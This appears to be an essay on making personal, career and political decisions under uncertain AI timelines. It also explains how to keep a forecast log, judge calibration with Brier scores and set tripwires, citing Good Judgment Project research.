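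*MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* (Landymore) reports that a student left MIT because, she said, she might not be alive to graduate. The same kind of threshold applies to her choice. Suppose each year of study costs $30,000 in fees and lost pay, and the degree adds $10,000 a year to a graduate's income for 30 years, or $300,000 in total. Ignoring interest, a student with one year left should finish unless they think there is at least a 90% chance that AI will make the degree worthless. For a student with all four years left, the threshold is 60%.

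An unfinished degree may be worth very little. Education Next's *Hey, Claude, Should I Go To College?* cites an analysis from Washington State in which students who left college without a qualification earned no more than people who had never enrolled. People who leave may differ from those who finish, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaving caused the low pay. The finding is still a reason to decide before enrolling rather than halfway through. A student who wants to leave for urgent work can ask for a leave of absence, which keeps her place open while she finds out whether the work suits her.

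Debt tempts people who expect the world to change before they have to repay. If someone borrows a dollar at 6% above inflation for ten years, she owes $1.79 in today's money. With money equally useful in both periods, borrowing wins once she gives more than a 44% chance that repayment won't matter. But suppose she gives that a 50% chance, and a 15% chance to a future in which AI has halved her income and her lender still wants the money. Each dollar she repays in that future hurts twice as much, so the expected cost of borrowing a dollar is

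1.79 × (0.35 + 2 × 0.15) = 1.16

and she should keep away from the loan even at 50%. A mortgage is different because it buys a home she would otherwise have to rent. The useful question there is whether she could keep up the payments for six months or a year on half her income. If she couldn't, she could look for a cheaper home or wait until she has saved more.

A table of scores can't settle whether to have children. Dagens PS reports that Krueger has chosen not to have any. Others who fear AI as much as he does might still want a child, because they think even a short life can be worth living or because they would bitterly regret having none if 2045 turned out normal. A couple can at least consider separately whether the child would have a life worth living and whether they could support the child if one of them lost their job. Fear of AI tends to merge these questions, but saving more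 helps only with the second.

Waiting can also remove options. A 30-year-old woman who waits two years will usually still be able to have a child, but at 40 the same wait may mean she can't. A couple who keep waiting for the forecast to become clear may end up childless without having chosen to be.

Decisions about health are simpler. Exercise and sleep make people feel better within weeks, so they are worthwhile even if AI changes the world very quickly. Smoking gives pleasure now and does most of its harm decades later, so someone could use short timelines as an excuse for it. But if AI does bring much better medicine, people will have to be alive to benefit. Someone who ignores a lump because they expect AI to cure cancer soon might die shortly before a cure arrives.

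### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

So far the forecaster has been thinking about her own welfare. People who want to influence how AI turns out face a harder question, because what they can achieve may depend on when AI arrives.

In Forethought's "Broad Timelines", Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking a short timeline or a long one. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. A book needs five years to have an impact, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. Writing another book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, though he once thought there was no time for it. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow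 for AI.

Suppose the next-best project pays off at once but would do only 70% as much good as the book. At Ord's 20%, the book's expected value is 80% of its full value, so it is the better choice. At 40%, its expected value falls to 60%, and the other project is better. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on how much more good the book would do, and it depends on the probability more than the phrase "broad timelines" suggests.

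Ord also argues that plans for a later arrival shouldn't assume the world will be the same as it is today. By 2035, different companies might lead in AI, China might make its own advanced chips, and voters might demand rules that politicians now refuse to consider. A campaign built around the current American president would perhaps be worthless by then, even though it would be useful in 2028.

His critics reply that weighting timelines by probability alone ignores *leverage*, the amount of good a person can expect to do if a given timeline is right. Few people are working on the problem now, so each of them may matter more if AI arrives soon. They also know more about a world where it arrives soon than one where it arrives later, including which companies are likely to build the AI and which politicians will be in office.

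A post on the blog Multiplier shows how much this can matter. Its example is someone who could start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% of the important decisions about AI will be made before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later.

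| | Job now | Master's first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by importance | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 |
| Counting work before 2029 three times | 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 | 63 |

The degree comes out slightly ahead until leverage is counted, which puts the job well ahead. The threefold weight comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey and, according to the post, could be completely wrong. But a weight of only 1.2 would make the options equal. The result also depends on the degree's assumed benefit, since the options would tie even with the threefold weight if the degree made her twice as effective.

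In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the general claim that people can do more good by focusing on short timelines. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the later worlds, people working on the problem have had longer to raise money, train colleagues and understand what they are doing. MacAskill and Taylor also estimate that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, partly because slower change makes it harder for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

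MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to make enough of a difference if extreme change comes soon. Donors probably can't, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. For people who want to improve the future that follows a safe transition, MacAskill and Taylor favour focusing on timelines of more than ten years. They describe their analysis as a rough note, and their figures for the value of entire futures are too speculative to base a career on. Their distinction between donors and experienced staff is more useful because it doesn't depend on those figures.

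Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that switching from a short-term plan to a long-term one is easier than the reverse, because if AI arrives late, there will be time to make a new plan. The exception is work such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end. He tentatively suggests acting as if AI will arrive on the date by which one gives it a 30% chance of arriving (the 30th percentile of one's forecast). On Ord's numbers, that would be around 2033. He would still have staff at AI companies focus on earlier dates, and students on later ones.

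Leverage seems a good reason for someone who already works on AI policy to favour work with early results. It doesn't give a nurse or a bricklayer a reason to change how they live, because it concerns how much good a person can do for others, and most people have no urgent AI work they could start soon.

AI timelines matter for some decisions, though some campaigners for a pause in AI development think they rarely change what anyone should do. These campaigners see people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They think a person who changes strategy with every new forecast has chosen too fragile a strategy. They are right about robust choices, which by definition don't depend on the date. But the best choice about the book or the master's degree changes at a date within the range that informed people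 defend, and a government deciding whether to act this year or in 2032 also needs an estimate of the date.

Mowshowitz asks for plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, but he has seen none that would make a good outcome likely if somebody builds it that year. Applied strictly to personal plans, his test would rule out nearly every doctorate, since hardly anyone who starts one now will finish by the end of 2027. The test works better for a whole life than for each project separately. A doctoral student who enjoys her research, sees her friends and has some savings will have lost one project if 2027 is extreme, and can still finish her degree if it isn't.

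### Choosing work and taking part in politics

Schrager expects wages to rise for work that AI can't do, such as caring for old people. That is plausible, but office workers who lose their jobs could move into care work and hold wages down. Someone choosing a career can prepare for either outcome by favouring skills that several employers want and avoiding long training that leads to only one narrow job.

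Some people leave well-paid work because of what it contributes to. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Krueger has turned down lucrative jobs in the industry. Someone considering the opposite move, into work on AI safety, can try a short project or a few months of volunteering to find out whether she has anything to contribute before she gives up her salary.

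People outside the industry get less guidance. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, he mainly appealed to other researchers. Fortune (2026) complained that he didn't say what an ordinary reader should do, though others suggested calling legislators.

Calling a legislator is worthwhile whether AI develops quickly or slowly, since it takes ten minutes and the country will need sensible rules either way. Legislators also seem unusually willing to listen. Mowshowitz quotes Soares on a Washington meeting that was planned with one member of Congress and ended up with at least six. A chart in the same post ranks AI 22nd out of 39 issues by voters' priorities, so a politician may not have heard from many constituents about it yet. A caller should still decide first which policy she wants, because a bad law is hard to reverse.

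Protests over AI have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and argues that the movement may need much broader support to achieve its goals. In April, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI, and the campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack. Even someone certain of an imminent catastrophe would have no good reason to think burning a house would prevent it, and the harm to the people inside can't be undone.

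### Living with the forecast

A forecaster can decide how much AI news to read by asking what news would change her plans. The 30-year-old who sees a 28% chance that her savings won't matter would stop saving if that chance reached 79%, which would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. METR's November report had a ratio of perhaps 2 to 4, and for a much narrower claim. She can therefore ignore the daily news when planning her pension. Ord also recommends following it less, because details about which company is ahead this week will mean little if AI arrives in 2035.

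Heavy news reading may also be bad for her. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver surveyed 4,675 Americans. People who had followed at least six hours of coverage a day in the following week reported higher levels of acute stress than people who had been at or near the attack. Anxious people may have watched more, so this doesn't prove that the coverage caused the stress.

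A randomised experiment gives better evidence, though about social media rather than news. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks in 2018. The users became slightly happier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and knew less about current events. That seems a good trade for someone whose choices don't depend on this week's events.

Limiting news won't stop her from worrying about what she already knows. In 1983, Thomas Borkovec and colleagues asked habitual worriers to postpone their worrying to a fixed half-hour each day. After four weeks, the worriers reported worrying less than people who had received no treatment. The method suits threats that a person can't control, because she can believe the danger is large and still agree that thinking about it in the middle of the night won't reduce it.

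Therapists often ask anxious patients to check how many of their fears come true. Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman had 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder record their worries, and about 91% of the ones they could check didn't come true within a month. This exercise may help with worries about a meeting or a medical test. It can't reassure anyone about an event in 2029, and a therapist who uses it that way asks the patient to ignore a forecast that may be reasonable. Cognitive behavioural therapy can still help with sleeplessness and constant checking, whatever the right probability is. Anyone who has slept or worked badly for several weeks because of AI should see a doctor, as they would for any other cause.

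Asked how people could become more resilient in the age of AI, David Krueger (2026) answered that reducing the risk of human extinction should come first, because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He has a point about governments and foundations, which could spend years helping people adapt to AI without making it safer. The argument is weaker for individuals, because humanity may survive even by Krueger's own estimate, and people who can sleep are more likely to help prevent extinction.

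Staying calm about a forecast is avoidance if it depends on not thinking about the forecast. A woman who estimates a 25% chance of extreme change, builds up an emergency fund, writes to her representative and returns to her ordinary life isn't avoiding it. Her brother, who changes the subject whenever AI comes up and won't ask whether he could pay his mortgage on half his salary, is avoiding it, though he may look just as calm. Reading about AI for three hours every night can also be avoidance if it replaces practical steps such as saving money or contacting a representative.

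## Keeping score and setting review dates

A forecaster who stops following the daily news still needs a way to check how good her forecasts are. A forecast of "transformative AI within five years" resolves only once, possibly not until December 2031. She can learn more and learn it sooner by also forecasting many smaller questions and writing down her answers.

### The forecast log

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes forecasters who excuse a miss by saying the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Both excuses are harder to make when the forecast was written down with a deadline.

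| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours for any model by 31 December 2027? If it publishes nothing, the answer is no. |
| Probability and date | 70%, 10 December 2026 |
| Reasons | The horizon was 3 hours in April 2026. Doubling every four months takes it to 24 hours in April 2027, and doubling every seven months in January 2028. |
| What would change the number | 12 hours by March: up to 85%. Still under 6 hours in June: down to 35%. |

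The reasons she writes down matter as much as the number. If METR reports 30 hours after switching to easier tasks, she will have been right by luck, and she will be able to recognize that only by checking her written reasons.

### Ten questions for 2027

The next table has ten questions with a deadline of 31 December 2027. The forecasts and the outcomes are invented.

| Kind | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
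|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours | 70% | Yes |
| Capability | OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 80% or more of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 70% | Yes |
| Adoption | Epoch AI puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $300 billion or more | 70% | No |
| Adoption | The US Census Bureau's business survey finds that at least 30% of firms use AI | 30% | Yes |
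| Employment | US unemployment reaches 6% in any month | 10% | No |
| Employment | US labour force participation falls below 61.5% in any month | 30% | No |
| Policy | Congress passes a law that requires outside safety tests of the most capable AI models | 10% | Yes |
| Policy | The US and China publish a joint statement on AI risk | 30% | No |
| Incidents | An AI company says it has paused a training run for at least a week over safety | 70% | No |
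| Incidents | A government blames a cyberattack run by AI for more than $1 billion in damage | 10% | No |

Her average Brier score is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% to everything. This is only weak evidence that she forecasts poorly. If all her probabilities had been exactly right and the questions were independent, her expected score would have been about 0.17, and she would still have done at least this badly about one time in eight.

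A calibration table groups the forecasts by the probability she stated.

| Stated probability | Questions | Happened | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 17 points |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 26 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 23 points |

The *standard error* is roughly how far luck alone typically moves the observed share. For n independent forecasts at probability p, it is

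√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error for a group of 70% forecasts is about 14 percentage points with 10 forecasts and 7 with 40. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the things she calls 70% likely happen only 60% of the time. She needs 84 forecasts at 70% alone for that 10-point gap to be twice the standard error.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because AI questions aren't independent. If a new training method works well, time horizons, agents' success rates and revenue will probably rise together, so someone who misjudges the pace of progress once can get half a list wrong. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and that the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

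If the outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, ten questions are worth 3.6 and forty are worth only 4.5. The standard error on forty 70% forecasts is then 21 points instead of 7, and no number of extra questions can make the list worth more than five independent ones. Another benchmark therefore adds little to her list. A question about Congress or the labour market adds more, because its answer depends on other things.

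She can test her calibration much faster on questions that aren't about AI. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes how Open Philanthropy had a calibration game made for its staff and then released it to the public. With a game like this, she can find out within days if she is right only 75% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, but the game doesn't test whether she understands AI.

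### What training and practice achieve

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and common errors such as overconfidence.

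The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time each question was open. The published scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the scale used above.

| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.195 |
| Alone, trained | 0.180 |
| Team, untrained | 0.160 |
| Team, trained | 0.140 |
| Teams of superforecasters | 0.095 |

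Training improved the score of people working alone by 8%, and joining a team improved an untrained person's score by 18%. The last row isn't a fair measure of the effect of elite teams, because the researchers filled those teams with the best performers from the year before. Within teams, people who commented more also tended to be more accurate. A lone forecaster can't easily join a team of 15, but she can swap reasons with two or three friends.

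Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment for all four years and found that training improved scores by 6–12% a year. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself. They counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so the results may not apply to less committed forecasters. They also didn't test the parts of the training separately. Forecasts that people explained with comparison classes were the most accurate, while those they explained with a post-mortem were the least. People usually write post-mortems after a bad miss, so this doesn't mean that post-mortems are harmful.

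A 10% improvement would be worth having, but the forecaster would never notice it in her own log. It would lower her expected score on the ten questions by about 0.02, while luck typically moves that score by 0.06. For evidence of the improvement, she has to rely on the experiment, which had hundreds of participants.

Training was designed to reduce bias, but it may work for a different reason. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) concluded that much of the project's success came from reducing noise, meaning errors that vary haphazardly from one judgment to the next. Someone who says 40% on Monday and 25% on Friday, with no news in between, has a noise problem. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* describes the effect of training on noise as small and the effect of teams as large. Estimating again without looking at the old entry, as she did to check for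 panic, also reveals noise. If the two estimates differ and she can't say why, she can use the average.

The project's best-known lesson is to change forecasts often and in small steps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of its forecasters and found that those who did this scored about half a standard deviation better than average. The typical change was 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for superforecasters. But small steps were mostly a sign that the first forecast had been good, so there was less to correct. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if everyone had made changes 20–30% larger, accuracy improved very slightly. Someone who starts from a bad forecast and copies the small steps will stay wrong for longer. Frequent revision seems the more useful habit, because people who revised often began no more accurate than others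 but ended up more accurate.

Even good forecasters do badly on some questions. One such question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following months. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, because they had been more confident that no one would be killed.

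All this evidence comes from short, clear questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warns that the results may not carry over from geopolitics to technology, or to events further away. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years out. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions hardly correlated with views on long-term risk. A good log is therefore a much stronger reason to trust the forecaster's 70% on next year's revenue than her 17% for TED-AI by the end of 2029, which has no close precedent and will happen at most once.

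According to AI Impacts, Tetlock suggests tackling a large question by finding a cluster of smaller ones whose answers bear on it. The forecaster can use those answers to score herself and to revise her long-range forecast.

### Review dates and tripwires

A *tripwire* is an observation, chosen in advance, that will change a forecast by a stated amount or trigger a stated action. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set tripwires based on things anyone can observe. They suggest dropping the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would tie each response to relevant evidence, so that help for workers depends on changes in the labour market rather than AI test scores.

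A private person can do the same with a page of notes and a few calendar dates. At the start of 2027, the forecaster gives a 17% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2029. Each row in the table shows what her estimate would become if she saw only the sign in that row.

| Review date | Sign | New forecast | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | OpenAI's agents succeed at 75% or more of four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 29% | Raise the emergency fund from six months' spending to nine |
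| 30 June | They succeed at less than 55% | 8% | Keep the fund at six months and put new savings into the pension |
| 30 September | AI does over half of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision | 24% | Take the evening course in electrical work this autumn |
| 30 September | It does less than 35% | 12% | Leave the course for another year |
| 31 December | Her employer has cut a tenth of jobs like hers and gives AI as the reason | 18% | Apply for other jobs and take on no new debt |

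She based the thresholds on the trends. OpenAI's figure for these tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, and if the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, it will reach about 70% by June. She thinks a result of 75% or more has a 50% chance if TED-AI is coming by the deadline and a 25% chance if it isn't, so it would double her odds. For a result below 55%, she puts the chances at 20% and 45%. A result in between is equally likely either way, so it wouldn't change her forecast. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, her three possible forecasts for June average to her current 17%, as they should.

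Good results at one company make good results at the other more likely, so if both signs appear, she shouldn't apply the full update for each. Doubling her odds for OpenAI's result and then raising them by half for Anthropic's would take her to 38%. She could decide now to move to about 32% instead.

The last row hardly affects her forecast, because a company can use AI far below TED-AI to cut jobs. It still requires the most urgent action because it concerns her own income.

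The review dates are useful even if none of the signs appears. On each date she can score any forecasts that have resolved, look for important evidence she failed to list, and record a new forecast with her reasons. Four reviews a year is a compromise, since an annual review could miss a fast change and daily reading mostly adds noise.

### How tripwires fail

An ambiguous tripwire can be crossed under one reading but not another. For example, Anthropic's estimates put the company either well past "substantially automates more than half of AI research" or only halfway there, depending on what counts as automation. The forecaster should name the publisher, the exact measure and the date, and say what happens if the publisher stops reporting.

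Some tripwires are clear but come too late to help. Losing her job would show that she needs savings, but by then she couldn't build them up. If she needs nine months to save the extra money and the figures she watches come out three months late, the change she is watching for has to happen a year before she needs the fund. If no sign gives that much warning, she has to act without one or accept an earlier sign that is more likely to be a false alarm.

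The failure a forecaster is most likely to miss is changing what counts as a sign after she sees the result. If OpenAI reports 76% in June, she may decide that the tasks were never a good test, even though she would have accepted 54% as proof that progress had slowed. Sometimes a change is justified, such as when OpenAI switches to an easier set of tasks. She should then mark the sign as void and write down why, instead of guessing what the old test would have shown. She can also give a friend a copy of the list in January and let the friend rule on doubtful cases. The friend will probably notice before she does if she only wants to void signs that point in the direction she didn't like.
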